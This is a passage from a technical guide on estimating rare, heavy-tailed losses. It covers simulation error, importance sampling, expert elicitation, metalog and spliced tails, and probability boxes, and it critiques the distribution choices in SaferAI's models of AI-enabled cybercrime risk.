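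## Sampling error in the far tail

A simulation, like a short claims record, can miss rare losses entirely, although the analyst can add more simulated years. With a 10% chance of an incident and the lognormal from the expert's range, a loss above $1 billion occurs in one year in 20,000. A simulation of 10,000 years has a 61% chance of containing no such year, and its curve then reaches zero before $1 billion, as if the loss were impossible. If it contains exactly one such year, the estimated chance is one in 10,000, which is twice the true figure. A simulation of this length cannot produce the true figure, because its estimates can only be multiples of one in 10,000.

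### Counting the years that matter

Suppose the true yearly chance of exceeding some amount is p, and the program simulates N years. The number of years above that amount has a mean of N × p and a variance of N × p × (1 − p). The relative error, meaning the standard deviation of the estimate divided by the true value, is therefore:

- relative error = √((1 − p) / (N × p)), or about 1 / √(N × p) when p is small

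The accuracy of a tail probability depends on how many simulated years exceed the amount, because N × p is the expected number of such years. Beck and Zuev (2015), in *Rare Event Simulation*, rearrange the formula to give the number of simulated years needed, which is 1 / (p × error²). An error of 10% requires 100 years above the amount, and therefore two million simulated years in the example.

| Simulated years | Expected years above $1 billion | Relative error |
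|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 141% |
| 100,000 | 5 | 45% |
| 1 million | 50 | 14% |
| 2 million | 100 | 10% |
| 200 million | 10,000 | 1% |

The formula has no term for the model's complexity. As Beck and Zuev point out, the accuracy of plain simulation doesn't depend on the number of inputs, so a model with 200 inputs needs no more runs than a model with one.

A rough estimate may be enough for a decision. The board's limit of 0.1% corresponds to ten years above $1 billion in a 10,000-year simulation. The lognormal model should produce an average of 0.5 such years, so its chance of producing ten is less than one in a billion, and 10,000 years are enough to show that it passes. If the model's true chance of exceeding $1 billion in a year were 0.12%, slightly over the limit, about a third of simulations of this length would wrongly show it passing.

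Some published simulations are much shorter. Ekelund and Iskoujina (2019), in *Cybersecurity Economics*, estimated a financial firm's value at risk from 1,000 simulated 12-month periods. In the running example, 1,000 years would have a 95% chance of containing no billion-dollar loss. They drew loss sizes from a normal distribution, whose largest values vary much less than a lognormal's, so their results probably looked steadier than they would have with a heavier tail.

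### The error in a percentile

An analyst may want the loss at a given percentile instead of the chance of exceeding a given loss. For n draws and a percentile q, written as a fraction such as 0.999:

- standard error = √(q × (1 − q) / n) / density at that percentile

Where the density is low, the draws around a percentile are far apart, so the estimate of that percentile is uncertain. For high percentiles, the error as a share of the loss is roughly 1 / √(n × (1 − q)) divided by the steepness of the tail on a log-log plot, where n is the number of draws and q is the percentile as a fraction. A flatter tail therefore gives a less accurate estimate from the same number of draws.

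With 10,000 draws of severity, about ten fall beyond the 99.9th percentile, so the sampling error in that count is about 1/√10, or 32%. Dividing this by the steepness of the tail gives the error in the estimated loss at that percentile. The lognormal's steepness there is 2.4, so its error is about 13%, or $100 million either side of $756 million. The error is 32% for the tail with an alpha of 1 and 45% for an alpha of 0.7.

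These figures are for 10,000 incidents. A 10,000-year simulation contains only about 1,000 incidents, so the lognormal's error at the 99.9th percentile of severity is about 42%. Shevchenko (2010), in *Calculation of aggregate loss distributions*, recommends at least 100,000 runs to estimate a 99.9th percentile.

### Averages that converge slowly or not at all

The relative error of a simulated mean is the coefficient of variation divided by √n. For a lognormal, the coefficient of variation is √(e^(sigma²) − 1), which is 2.5 when sigma is 1.4. With 10,000 draws, the error is 2.5%. For the sigma of 3.07 that fits public cyber losses, the coefficient is 111, and the error with the same number of draws is 111%. Reducing the error to 10% would take about 1.2 million draws.

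The simulation's error estimate can also be far too small. When sigma is 3.07, the largest 1 in 10,000 losses, those above roughly $26 billion, contribute a quarter of the mean. A simulation of 10,000 incidents has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Its average is then about a quarter too low, and the standard deviation used to calculate the error estimate is also too low.

The square-root rule requires a finite variance, as *Reducing Estimation Uncertainty Using Normalizing Flows and Stratification* (2026) states when it sets out the usual confidence interval. A Pareto tail with an alpha between 1 and 2 doesn't meet this condition. *Heavy-tailed distributions for agent-based economic modelling* gives the rule for this case, in which the error shrinks in proportion to:

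- n^−(1 − 1/alpha)

With an alpha of 1.5 the exponent is −1/3, so ten times the accuracy takes 1,000 times as many draws, instead of the usual 100. With the alpha of 1.24 that Dacorogna and colleagues estimated from French complaints, it takes about 150,000 times as many. Software will still print a standard error, because any finite set of draws has a standard deviation, but the number doesn't have its usual meaning.

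If the mean is infinite, more draws make the average larger instead of more accurate. With the alpha 1 tail, the average loss in a typical simulation is about $56 million after 10,000 draws and $79 million after a million. With an alpha of 0.7, once the number of draws is large, each tenfold increase multiplies the average by about 2.7. No sampling technique can fix this, because there is no finite value for the average to approach.

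### Spending draws where the losses are

The simplest remedy is to run the simulation for longer. A laptop can draw two million lognormal losses in about a second, so a longer run is enough for a model with one or two inputs. Shevchenko notes that the program needs to store only the largest losses to estimate high percentiles. Computing time becomes a problem with nested simulation, where 1,000 sets of parameters with two million years each require two billion simulated years.

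In the example, nine in ten simulated years are known in advance to contain no incident. The program can skip those years, draw only severities, and multiply the resulting chance by the 10% chance of an incident. Reaching an error of 10% then takes 200,000 draws instead of two million simulated years. The saving is small when most years have incidents. If frequency and severity share a cause, such as weak controls, the analyst must simulate years with weak controls separately from the others, then weight the results by the share of years in each group.

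Stratification applies the same idea to severity. The analyst divides the distribution into bands, chooses how many draws each band gets, and weights the results by the bands' true probabilities. Suppose 5,000 of 10,000 draws come from the top 1% of losses, which start at $260 million. About 5% of those draws exceed $1 billion, so the simulation has about 250 exceedances instead of five, and the error falls from 45% to 6%.

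The method works well for one input, but ten inputs with ten bands each make ten billion combinations. It is also less useful for estimating averages under a power law, because the top band has no upper limit. If the variance is infinite, the average within that band converges as slowly as it would without the method.

### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the program draws from a distribution that produces more large losses and then corrects for having done so. For the lognormal in the example, it could go like this:

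1. Draw losses from a lognormal with the same sigma but a median of $1 billion instead of $10 million. Half of them will exceed $1 billion.
2. Give each loss above $1 billion a weight equal to its original density divided by its density in the new distribution. A loss just above $1 billion has a weight of about 0.0045, and a loss of $10 billion has a weight of about 0.00002.
3. Give every other loss a weight of zero.
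4. Average the weights over all the draws.

The average is an unbiased estimate of the 0.05% chance that an incident costs more than $1 billion. About 370 draws give a relative standard error of 10%, compared with 200,000 for plain sampling of severities.

A distribution suited to one part of the curve can be bad for another. Here, draws near $10 million would be very rare and each would have a weight over 200, so the estimated chance of exceeding $10 million would be erratic. Taking half the draws from the original distribution solves this, because no weight can then exceed 2.

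The standard method, exponential tilting, multiplies the density by an exponential function of the loss. It is often close to optimal for light tails, according to *Tail asymptotics of light-tailed Weibull-like sums* (2017). It doesn't work for heavy tails, because the product grows without limit and so isn't a probability distribution. Shifting the lognormal works only because it tilts the logarithm of the loss instead.

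The sampling distribution must also have a heavy enough tail. If an analyst used the shifted lognormal to study the alpha 1 tail, the weights would increase without limit as losses grew, and their variance would be infinite. Most simulations would miss the rare draws with enormous weights, and so give too low an estimate and too narrow an error bar. A Pareto distribution with a smaller alpha avoids the problem.

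Annual totals need another approach, because an extreme total usually comes from one enormous loss. Inflating all ten losses in a year would mostly produce years that almost never occur. Hult and Svensson (2009), in *Efficient calculation of risk measures by importance sampling*, study algorithms that draw the losses one at a time. While the total is below the threshold, the program sometimes draws an ordinary loss and sometimes one large enough to cover a set fraction of the remaining gap. If the total is still below the threshold before the last draw, the program draws a loss large enough to close the gap. For power-law tails, the relative error stays bounded however high the threshold is. But their result for expected shortfall requires an alpha above 2, and the estimates of alpha for cyber and banking losses are all below 2.

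A related method by Asmussen and Kroese replaces part of the simulation with a formula. The program draws nine of the ten losses, calculates the chance that the tenth is the largest and big enough to push the total over the threshold, and multiplies by ten. Each run then gives a small probability instead of a yes or no. *On importance sampling with mixtures for random walks with heavy tails* (2009) reports that this method also has bounded relative error for power-law tails.

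Such guarantees describe the limit as the threshold goes to infinity, and the method can fail well before that. Botev, Salomone and Mackinlay (2017), in *Accurate Computation of the Distribution of Sums of Dependent Log-Normals*, tested Asmussen and Kroese's method on 30 independent lognormals with a sigma of 0.25. At one threshold, ten million runs gave a probability about 5,000 times smaller than their own, more accurate method. That probability was below one in a quadrillion, too small to matter to a board, and the two methods agreed where the probability was about one in 2,000. Positive correlation is a more practical concern. Botev and colleagues found that it makes the variance of several existing methods increase sharply, and that this may not be visible in the simulation's output.

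With many inputs, a good sampling distribution is hard to find. Beck and Zuev describe an alternative called subset simulation, which approaches the tail in stages. The program keeps the worst 10% of an initial set of runs, makes small random changes to their inputs, and accepts only changes that keep the loss above the level all of those runs reached. It then repeats the process from the new runs, so each stage reaches losses about a tenth as likely as the stage before. By their formula, this cuts the number of runs by a factor of about 800 for a one-in-a-million event, but only about 30 for a one-in-20,000 year.

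### Replacing the simulation with a formula

The principle of a single big jump also gives a formula for annual totals when losses are independent and heavy-tailed. The 99.9th percentile of the total is roughly the loss that a single incident has a 0.1%/N chance of exceeding, where N is the expected number of incidents per year.

Shevchenko calculated near-exact percentiles for lognormal losses with a median of 1 and a sigma of 2, which provide a check on the formula. The last column adds the average total loss for the year, to allow for the ordinary incidents.

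| Expected incidents a year | 99.9th percentile of the total | One-loss formula | Formula plus average total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 105.4 | 104.9 | 105.6 |
| 10 | 1,779 | 1,699 | 1,773 |
| 1,000 | 21,149 | 13,450 | 20,840 |

The plain formula is very accurate when incidents are rare, but it is 36% too low at 1,000 incidents a year, when ordinary losses make up much of the total. It is more accurate when the severity distribution has a fatter tail. For a generalized Pareto severity with an infinite mean and 1,000 incidents a year, it is 1.3% too low, which is less than the 2.6% standard error of Shevchenko's simulation of a million years. Adding the mean as a correction is impossible in that case because the mean is infinite, but little correction is needed.

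Correlation causes much larger errors in the formula. Because a Gaussian copula has no tail dependence, the formula gives the same answer for lognormals at any correlation below 1. For the ten losses in the earlier example, it gives $1.83 billion, while the 99.9th percentile with a correlation of 0.5 is about $4.1 billion. Botev and colleagues give a more extreme case, in which the true probability was about 1.2% and the formula gave roughly one in 10^26. In that case, the formula became useful only for probabilities below about 10^−233.

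When losses are independent, an analyst can also calculate the distribution of their total almost exactly by rounding them to a grid and combining them with the fast Fourier transform. For 0.1 incidents a year, Shevchenko's program took 0.17 seconds, while simulating 100 million years took three minutes and still left an error of 0.25%. However, the grid has to end somewhere, and the transform wrongly assigns any probability beyond that point to smaller losses. In one test with 100 incidents a year, a grid that ended 40% above the 99.9th percentile made that percentile 13% too low. Shevchenko corrects this by shrinking the tail before the transform and restoring it afterwards. The method still has difficulty with dependence between different risks, which simulation handles easily.

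### Reporting a band

An exceedance probability should be reported with the number of runs used to estimate it. Before the simulation, Beck and Zuev treat the unknown probability as equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. After k exceedances in N runs, the probability has a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and N − k + 1. If 10,000 simulated years contain no loss above $1 billion, the analyst can report a 95% chance that the model's true probability is below 0.03%. If they contain one such loss, the 95% range is 0.002% to 0.056%. The zero result is enough to satisfy the board's 0.1% limit, but it would be wrong to report the chance as zero.

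For a percentile, Shevchenko takes the band directly from the sorted losses, which avoids estimating the density. With 10,000 severity draws, an average of 10 exceed the true 99.9th percentile, and there is a 97.5% chance that between 4 and 17 do. The band therefore runs from the 18th-largest draw to the 4th-largest. In a typical simulation, the band is about $590 million to $1.1 billion for the lognormal and $2.8 billion to $12.5 billion for the alpha 1 tail. The method doesn't depend on the shape of the distribution and works even if the mean is infinite.

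Both bands require independent runs. Subset simulation does not meet this condition because each run starts from an earlier one. Nested simulation does not meet it either, because many years share the same value of sigma. For example, 1,000 values of sigma with 10,000 years each produce ten million years but only 1,000 independent curves, so the analyst should estimate the error from how much those curves differ.

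When no formula applies, the analyst can repeat the simulation 20 or more times with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random number generator) and plot the curves together. Many models fix the seed so that colleagues can reproduce a result, but this also makes a tail based on only two or three runs look stable.

### Errors that more runs leave in place

With two million simulated years, the 95% band for the lognormal's yearly chance of a billion-dollar loss runs from about one in 25,000 to one in 17,000. This band measures only how far the simulated estimate may be from the model's exact value. The chance rises to one in 2,000 if the tail above $100 million is a Pareto with an alpha of 1. It rises to about one in 530 if either the expert's 90% ranges contain the true value only 70% of the time or the four factors behind the loss have a correlation of 0.5.

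Much smaller errors in the inputs also matter. *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty* (2009) warns that when losses vary widely, a 5% standard error in the parameters can raise a bank's estimated capital substantially. In the example, raising sigma by 5%, from 1.40 to 1.47, makes a billion-dollar loss about 70% more likely, which puts its probability far outside the band. Simulating a billion years would narrow the band around one in 20,000, but it would not make a sigma of 1.40 any more likely to be right.

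## Ways to avoid fixing the tail by default

To check whether a lognormal was the right curve for the expert's range, the analyst needs something from outside the simulation, such as another answer from the expert, loss data from other firms, or a comparison of several curves, because simulating more years can't settle the question. Someone still has to make a judgment about rare losses, but they make it deliberately.

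### Asking for a more extreme percentile

The easiest method is to ask the expert what loss only one incident in 100 would exceed. Suppose the expert gives a median of $10 million and a 99th percentile of $500 million. The example's lognormal has a 99th percentile of only $260 million, and under it the chance of a loss above $500 million is 0.26% instead of 1%. A lognormal can match both $100 million at the 95th percentile and $500 million at the 99th only if its 5th percentile is about $42,000. The expert put the 5th percentile at $1 million, so no lognormal fits all the estimates.

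The Pareto tail with an alpha of 1 fits exactly, because a loss five times as large is a fifth as likely to be exceeded. For a Pareto tail that starts at the 95th percentile, the two percentiles determine the tail index:

- alpha = ln 5 / ln(99th percentile / 95th percentile)

The result is sensitive to the expert's answer. The table shows what happens if the answer is half or double $500 million.

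| Expert's 99th percentile | Tail index | 99.9th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| $250 million | 1.76 | $930 million | 0.09% |
| $500 million | 1.0 | $5 billion | 0.5% |
| $1 billion | 0.70 | $27 billion | 1% |

The board may not need the tail index. If 1% of incidents cost more than $500 million, then at most 1% cost more than $1 billion, whatever the shape of the tail. The yearly chance of a loss above $1 billion is therefore at most 0.1%, which is the board's limit. An analyst who knows which threshold matters should ask about a loss near it or for the chance of exceeding it.

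The same answer constrains larger losses much less. A log-t distribution with about 4.6 degrees of freedom also matches all four of the expert's numbers, and its chance of a billion-dollar loss is 0.55%, close to the Pareto's 0.5%. But its 99.9th percentile is nearly $12 billion, compared with the Pareto's $5 billion.

Percentiles nearer the middle are easier to judge but distinguish less well between shapes. *On the elicitation of continuous, symmetric, unimodal distributions* (2008) shows that a normal, a t with five degrees of freedom and a Cauchy, which has a very fat tail, can all fit an expert's median and quartiles. Asking for the 10th and 90th percentiles helps, but not always enough to tell the shapes apart. When the three curves share the same quartiles, their chances of exceeding the normal's 90th percentile are 10%, 11% and 15%, and their chances of exceeding its 99th are 1%,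 2.7% and 9%.

### Can experts judge rare losses?

Evidence suggests that people estimate extreme percentiles poorly. Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the true value, so the top of each range was a 99th percentile. Even after practice, about 20% of the ranges missed the true value. If half of those misses were on the high side, the true value exceeded the stated 99th percentile ten times as often as it should have.

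Hydrologists have more experience with such questions. In *Using the classical model for structured expert judgment to estimate extremes*, Rongen, Morales-Nápoles and Kok (2024) asked seven of them to estimate the flows exceeded on average once in 10 years and once in 1,000 years for each of ten tributaries of the river Meuse. The researchers could check the 10-year estimates against measurements they had withheld from the experts.

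They scored the answers with the classical model, also called Cooke's method:

1. Each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for every quantity.
2. The analyst counts how many true values fall into each of the four resulting bands, which should hold 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of them.
3. A statistical test produces a p-value for the match, and a low p-value indicates a poorly calibrated expert.
4. The analyst multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, and uses the product as the expert's weight.

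Only two of the seven experts had a p-value above 0.05, and the lowest was about two in 100 million. Most experts guessed too low, and many measured flows were above their 95th percentiles. The method therefore gave nearly all the weight to the best two, but they disagreed about the tail. One put the 1,000-year flow at twice the 10-year flow for every tributary, while the other's ratios ranged from 1.6 to 7. No river has a record long enough to show which expert was right. Rongen and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes skill at the 10-year level carries over to the 1,000-year level.

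Losses are probably harder to judge than floods. The experts' estimates of 1,000-year flows were on average only 2.3 times their estimates of 10-year flows. For severity, the equivalent step from the 90th percentile to the 99.9th multiplies the loss by 13 under the example's lognormal and by 83 with the alpha 1 tail.

An analyst also can't correct for overconfidence by simply widening every answer. In the experiments reported in *Quantile Judgments of Lognormal Losses*, participants saw losses from past typhoons and predicted the loss from a future one. Their 50% ranges were too wide, mainly because they overestimated the 75th percentile. People more often give ranges that are too narrow, but this result may not extend to percentiles as high as the 99th.

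Experts seem to give better estimates when the question is concrete. *Expert judgment-based reliability analysis of the Dutch flood defense system* asked experts which river flows would cause at least one dike to fail, and got plausible yearly failure probabilities, between one in 30 and one in 17,000. When it instead asked experts to correct an existing model's results, the probabilities were mostly too high to be believable. For a loss model, this suggests first asking what would have to go wrong for an incident to cost $1 billion, then asking how likely that is.

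### Metalog distributions

With four or five percentiles, an analyst needs a curve that can pass through all of them. Keelin (2016) introduced the metalog distributions for this purpose. A metalog is a formula for the loss at each percentile, and the analyst can add terms to make it more flexible. The version for quantities that can't be negative, called the log metalog when the lower bound is zero, applies the formula to the logarithm of the loss. With four terms, and the percentile y written as a fraction, it is:

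- ln(loss) = a1 + a2 × L + a3 × (y − 0.5) × L + a4 × (y − 0.5), where L = ln(y / (1 − y))

Each percentile from the expert gives one equation. Khokhlov (2021) points out in *Conditional Value at Risk and Partial Moments for the Metalog Distributions* that the equations are linear in the coefficients, so they are easy to solve. Four percentiles determine four coefficients exactly. If there are more percentiles than coefficients, the analyst uses least squares. Simulation is also easy, because the program can put a random y straight into the formula.

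The practitioner's blog post RISK-ACADEMY's *Flexible distribution is better than Triangular or PERT* recommends such curves because they don't require a maximum. It promises a tail that "naturally follows the rest of your distribution". But many tails can follow from the same percentiles, and the choice of formula selects one:

| Curve | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile | Tail index | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
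|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $260 million | $756 million | None | 0.05% |
| Log metalog, three terms, fitted to the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles | $364 million | $2.2 billion | 1.28 | 0.28% |
| Log metalog, three terms, fitted to those and the 99th by least squares | $463 million | $3.3 billion | 1.18 | 0.41% |
| Log metalog, four terms, fitted to the same four percentiles | $500 million | $5.1 billion | 0.99 | 0.50% |

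The lognormal and the first metalog match the same three percentiles, but the metalog makes a billion-dollar loss more than five times as likely. The metalog's tail is a power law because ln(loss) grows in proportion to L far into the tail. The last two rows use the same four answers from the expert, but the mean is finite with three terms and infinite with four. An analyst who thinks of the number of terms as a technical setting could choose between a finite and an infinite mean without noticing.

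The choice of bounds affects the tail even more. A metalog with no bounds, fitted to the loss in dollars, has an exponential tail. A lower bound of zero gives it a power-law tail, and adding an upper bound ends the tail at that bound.

Some fits are not valid distributions. The unbounded metalog fails for the example, although Rongen and colleagues describe the metalog as able to fit any three percentiles exactly. Its formula gives a larger loss at the 4th percentile ($1.3 million) than at the 5th ($1 million), which is impossible. The log metalog can fail too. If the expert adds a 75th percentile of $23 million, a five-term curve fits all five percentiles and is valid, but at $25 million the fitted density is negative for some of the smallest losses. SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) shows six fits to one dataset. The six-term fit has a second peak, and the nine-term fit has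 a negative density. An analyst should plot the density before using any metalog with more than a few terms.

Another flexible family, the Johnson quantile-parameterized distributions, also starts from three percentiles. When the quantity has only a lower bound, the tail is always lognormal. *The Generalized Johnson Quantile-Parameterized Distribution System* adds a separate parameter for the tail, so the analyst can change it independently of the body. This makes the choice of tail visible, though the analyst still has to decide what value the parameter should have.

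### Joining an expert's body to a borrowed tail

If the expert can't judge the 99th percentile, the analyst can take the tail index from loss data. Splicing joins two distributions at a chosen loss, as the earlier examples did at $100 million. In each simulated incident, the program draws a percentile y. If y is below 0.95, it looks up the loss in the lognormal. Otherwise:

- loss = $100 million × (0.05 / (1 − y))^(1/alpha)

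The point where the tail is attached can matter as much as the tail index. The next table shows the example's lognormal with a tail with an alpha of 1 attached at different points.

| Joining point | Loss at that point | Resulting 95th percentile | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th percentile | $32 million | $130 million | 0.65% |
| 90th percentile | $60 million | $120 million | 0.60% |
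| 95th percentile | $100 million | $100 million | 0.50% |
| 99th percentile | $260 million | $100 million | 0.26% |
| 99.9th percentile | $756 million | $100 million | 0.08% |

The 95th percentile is a sensible default for joining the tail because the expert's information ends there. Joining it lower changes the upper end of the expert's range, while joining it far higher lets the lognormal determine losses the expert never described.

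An analyst might prefer to splice at the point where the two curves meet smoothly. That point is close to $100 million for an alpha of 1.5, about $33 million for an alpha of 1, and about $15 million for an alpha of 0.7, which is well inside the expert's range. Splicing at $100 million with an alpha of 1 makes the density drop abruptly by about a third, which looks odd on a density plot but leaves only a slight kink in the loss exceedance curve.

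The splice point should also lie within the range of losses that the index describes. Maillart and Sornette's power law starts at 70,000 stolen identities, or about $14 million at a flat $201 each, so a splice at $100 million is above the start of their tail. But it is far above every loss in the French complaints, so no data would support using the index from those complaints there.

How fat a tail is plausible depends on the field. Rongen and colleagues had only 30 to 70 yearly maximum flows for each tributary, too few to estimate the tail's shape, so they used a prior from earlier research on natural processes. That prior excludes any tail index below 2, which may be right for rivers but would rule out every estimate for cyber and banking losses described earlier.

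Their study also combined experts and data the other way round, using measurements for ordinary floods and experts for extreme ones. With measurements alone, the 95% range for the Meuse's 1,000-year flow at the Dutch border was 4,000 to about 9,000 cubic metres a second. Adding the experts' 1,000-year estimates narrowed the range, while the measurements kept the curve accurate for common floods. A firm that has recorded many small incidents but no large ones could do the same if it has a way to score its experts.

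A simulation based on historical records can miss extremes even when it covers many years. The Dutch authorities' flood model resamples past weather, and in 50,000 simulated years it never produced a summer flow as large as the one in July 2021.

### Probability boxes

A probability box, or p-box, replaces the single curve with a lower and an upper one. The true curve can be anywhere between them, and the analyst doesn't say which position is more likely. Its width at $1 billion depends on what the analyst is willing to assume:

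| Assumption | Chance of more than $1 billion, given an incident | Chance in a year |
|---|---|---|
| The expert's 90% range only | 0 to 5% | 0 to 0.5% |
| The range and a 99th percentile of $500 million | 0 to 1% | 0 to 0.1% |
| The same, with a 99.9th percentile of $5 billion | 0.1% to 1% | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| A Pareto tail from $100 million, alpha between 0.7 and 1.5 | 0.16% to 1% | 0.016% to 0.1% |
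| A lognormal with a median of $10 million and a sigma between 1.40 and 2.22 | 0.05% to 1.9% | 0.005% to 0.19% |

The expert's range alone still isn't enough for the board to decide, but the first two rows show that adding one more percentile would be. The results in the last row also fall on both sides of the limit, even though that row assumes a lognormal distribution.

To carry boxes through a model, the analyst draws two values for each input at every random draw, one from each edge of its box, and runs the model once with the values from each edge. If the loss rises with every input and the inputs are independent, the two sets of results form the edges of the final box. If the inputs are not independent, the analyst needs the wider bounds for unknown dependence.

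Boxes widen quickly as a model grows. If ten incidents each have a 0 to 5% chance of costing more than $1 billion, the chance that at least one does is between 0 and 40% if they are independent, and between 0 and 50% if their dependence is unknown. The bounds on the mean are even wider. For a single incident, the expert's range implies only that the mean is at least $5.9 million, and it could be infinite. A box is therefore most useful when even its upper edge is acceptable, because the board can then approve the risk without debating the distribution's shape.

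### Running several shapes side by side

An analyst can instead run the same model with several plausible shapes and report all the results. Jackson and colleagues argue for a larger-scale version of this approach in AI risk modelling, using several models built on different structural assumptions. Confidence in the estimate increases if the models agree, and any disagreement shows which assumptions matter most. Jackson and colleagues also suggest averaging the results, and point to weather forecasting, where forecasters get better-calibrated forecasts by weighting each model by how well it has predicted.

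Any weights used to average the results from different input distributions would be a matter of opinion, because billion-dollar losses have hardly ever happened and nobody can score the distributions on them. Weather forecasters, by contrast, can check their models every day. The fattest tail also dominates the average. An equal-weight average of the lognormal, the three-term log metalog and the Pareto tails with alphas of 1.5 and 1 gives a 0.25% chance of a billion-dollar loss, and half of that comes from the alpha 1 tail. The average of the means is infinite however little weight that tail gets. Reporting each result beside its assumptions is more informative than reporting only the average.

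Agreement among the four shapes can also mislead if they share a flaw. All four match the expert's range and pass the board's test, but if the expert's 90% ranges contain the truth only 70% of the time, even the lognormal fails the test. The set of runs should therefore include a wider range as well as different tails.

Jackson and colleagues add that models may give different loss sizes but the same best precaution, which may be enough for a decision. With heavy tails, however, the best precaution can also depend on the tail's shape. Suppose a firm can either halve the chance of an incident or isolate its systems so that no incident costs more than $100 million. Halving the chance reduces the expected loss by 50% whatever the shape. Isolating the systems doesn't reduce it at all under a PERT that stops at $100 million, but reduces it by 22% under the lognormal and 32% with an alpha of 1.5.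 Below an alpha of about 1.24, isolation becomes the better choice.

How conservative the analyst should be depends on what the estimate is for. Jackson and colleagues suggest using upper-bound estimates to enforce a risk threshold, while rougher estimates may be adequate for choosing between precautions.

### Whether a simple default is good enough

All these methods take time, and many analysts' software offers only a few distribution shapes. RISK-ACADEMY criticizes PERT and triangular distributions but calls them "infinitely better" than ignoring uncertainty. Jackson and colleagues report that simpler models may give more stable results when data are poor, and that the aim is to support reasonable decisions rather than to predict perfectly.

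A default distribution shape is reasonable for ordinary losses. A firm that compares 50 routine risks, or budgets for an average year, will learn more from 50 rough ranges than from one carefully modelled tail. Using the same shape for every risk also makes the firm's estimates consistent with one another.

For rare losses, the expert's own numbers can be better than a default curve. If the expert gives a 5% chance of a loss above $100 million and a PERT distribution reduces that chance to zero, the board would be better off reading the expert's answer than running the model. An analyst who must use a default can at least compare its 95th and 99th percentiles with the expert's beliefs before showing anyone the curve.

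## What published AI risk models assume

SaferAI's models of AI-enabled cybercrime, published in December 2025, use several of the defaults from the earlier sections. Murray and colleagues describe the general method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states.

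Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage when it does. The researchers estimate these factors at three levels of AI. At the lowest level, AI gives attackers negligible help. The middle level is the best AI available in October 2025, and the highest is a hypothetical system that can solve every task in two hacking benchmarks (standard test sets). For each level, a simulation produces a distribution of worldwide yearly damage from the kind of attack the model covers.

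The researchers advise against using their exact figures for decisions. Their choices of distribution are still worth examining, because other modelers may copy them.

### Beta and PERT inputs

For each factor, experts answer the four questions described earlier, giving a range, a best guess and their level of confidence in the range. Murray and colleagues use the best guess as the mode of the distribution and the ends of the range as percentiles. This avoids the common shortcut of treating the ends of an expert's 90% range as absolute limits. They fit a beta distribution to each probability and a PERT distribution to each quantity without a natural upper limit, such as damage.

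The modelers give several reasons for using beta distributions. A beta distribution can be highly skewed in either direction, and using one family throughout keeps the model simple. It is also easy to update after observing successes and failures. It has upper and lower limits, which they say completely prevent impossible estimates.

These are good reasons for probabilities, which can't exceed 100%, but weaker ones for damage. Only negative damage is clearly impossible, and a lognormal excludes that too. Counts of successes and failures also can't be used to update an estimate of an amount of money. The PERT's upper limit is only a by-product of the fit. Murray and colleagues list the lognormal as an alternative for costs but leave it out of this first version for simplicity.

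Their PERT fit also requires a minimum above zero, so it can't match a very wide range. The expert in the running example gave a 90% range of $1 million to $100 million and a best guess of $10 million. A PERT that starts just above zero and keeps the 95th percentile at $100 million has a maximum of about $200 million. Its 5th percentile is nearly $4 million instead of $1 million, and its mean is $40 million. This PERT makes a billion-dollar value impossible, yet its mean is about 50% higher than the lognormal's.

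### A curve of expected harm

The models' output shows uncertainty about the expected damage in a year, which is the average over all the ways the year could turn out. Although it looks like a loss curve, it doesn't show how much actual damage would vary from year to year.

The difference comes from the simulation loop. In the single loop described earlier, each run draws the parameters and then a loss. SaferAI's loop draws a value for every factor and multiplies them. It doesn't simulate individual attacks, so all the randomness represents the experts' uncertainty about the averages. The simulated experts are language models answering in place of people, and their instructions call for a 90% interval "reflecting your confidence in your estimation, not reflecting variance within a population".

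In the running example, an incident has a 10% chance of happening each year and a mean loss of $26.6 million, so the expected yearly loss is $2.7 million. If the expert is unsure of the mean and puts it between $10 million and $70 million, a curve of expected yearly loss would lie mostly between $1 million and $7 million. It would show practically no chance of exceeding $100 million, although the firm's actual loss exceeds that amount in one year in 200.

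The two kinds of curve can be close when a year contains many attacks. If 1,000 attacks succeed and each has the lognormal severity from the example, the standard deviation of the yearly total is only about 8% of its mean. But with the sigma of 3.07 that fits public cyber losses, the standard deviation is about 3.5 times the mean, so the expected damage is a poor predictor of the damage in any particular year. The difference between the curves probably matters most for rare attacks, such as sabotage of large infrastructure.

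Murray and colleagues give two examples of claims that their method should support: a probability that annual damage will exceed a stated amount, and 90% confidence that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion. The simulation supports only the claim about expected damage, though they acknowledge in the cybercrime report that decision-makers may prefer the probability of exceeding an amount.

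They also acknowledge that their method probably underestimates total risk when losses are fat-tailed, because their estimates describe uncertainty around the mean. They recommend modelling tail risks separately and say damage per attack is likely to have a fat tail.

An expert's estimate of the mean should include catastrophes, but Murray and colleagues say people find it hard to judge the size and likelihood of extreme events intuitively. In the lognormal distribution fitted to public cyber losses, the costliest 5% of incidents contribute 92% of the mean, so an expert who pictures ordinary attacks when asked for the average will miss most of it.

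### One expert at a time

SaferAI's program picks one expert at random in each run and uses that expert's estimate for every factor, which keeps a pessimist's estimates together. Suppose there are two experts, and one's estimate for each of the four factors is three times the other's. Half the results are then 81 times as large as the other half, and the average is 41 times the lower result. If the program picked an expert separately for each factor, the average would be only 16 times the lower result, and the highest result would appear in one run in 16 instead of one in two.

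This sampling captures disagreement between experts but not how one expert's errors may be correlated. Murray and colleagues use no copulas, but their method lets them add any shared cause they can identify, such as an attacker's skill, as an input that affects several steps. They acknowledge leaving out some dependencies, including that a higher chance of success should attract more attackers.

The models do account for one important shared cause, the AI's capability. Experts estimate most factors separately for each capability level, so moving to a more capable system can raise several factors together. This partly addresses a criticism from Jackson and colleagues, whose 2026 paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts. They report that most current models assume independent parameters and that the assumption is rarely justified. They point out that a language model that is good at one step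 of an attack is likely to be good at others.

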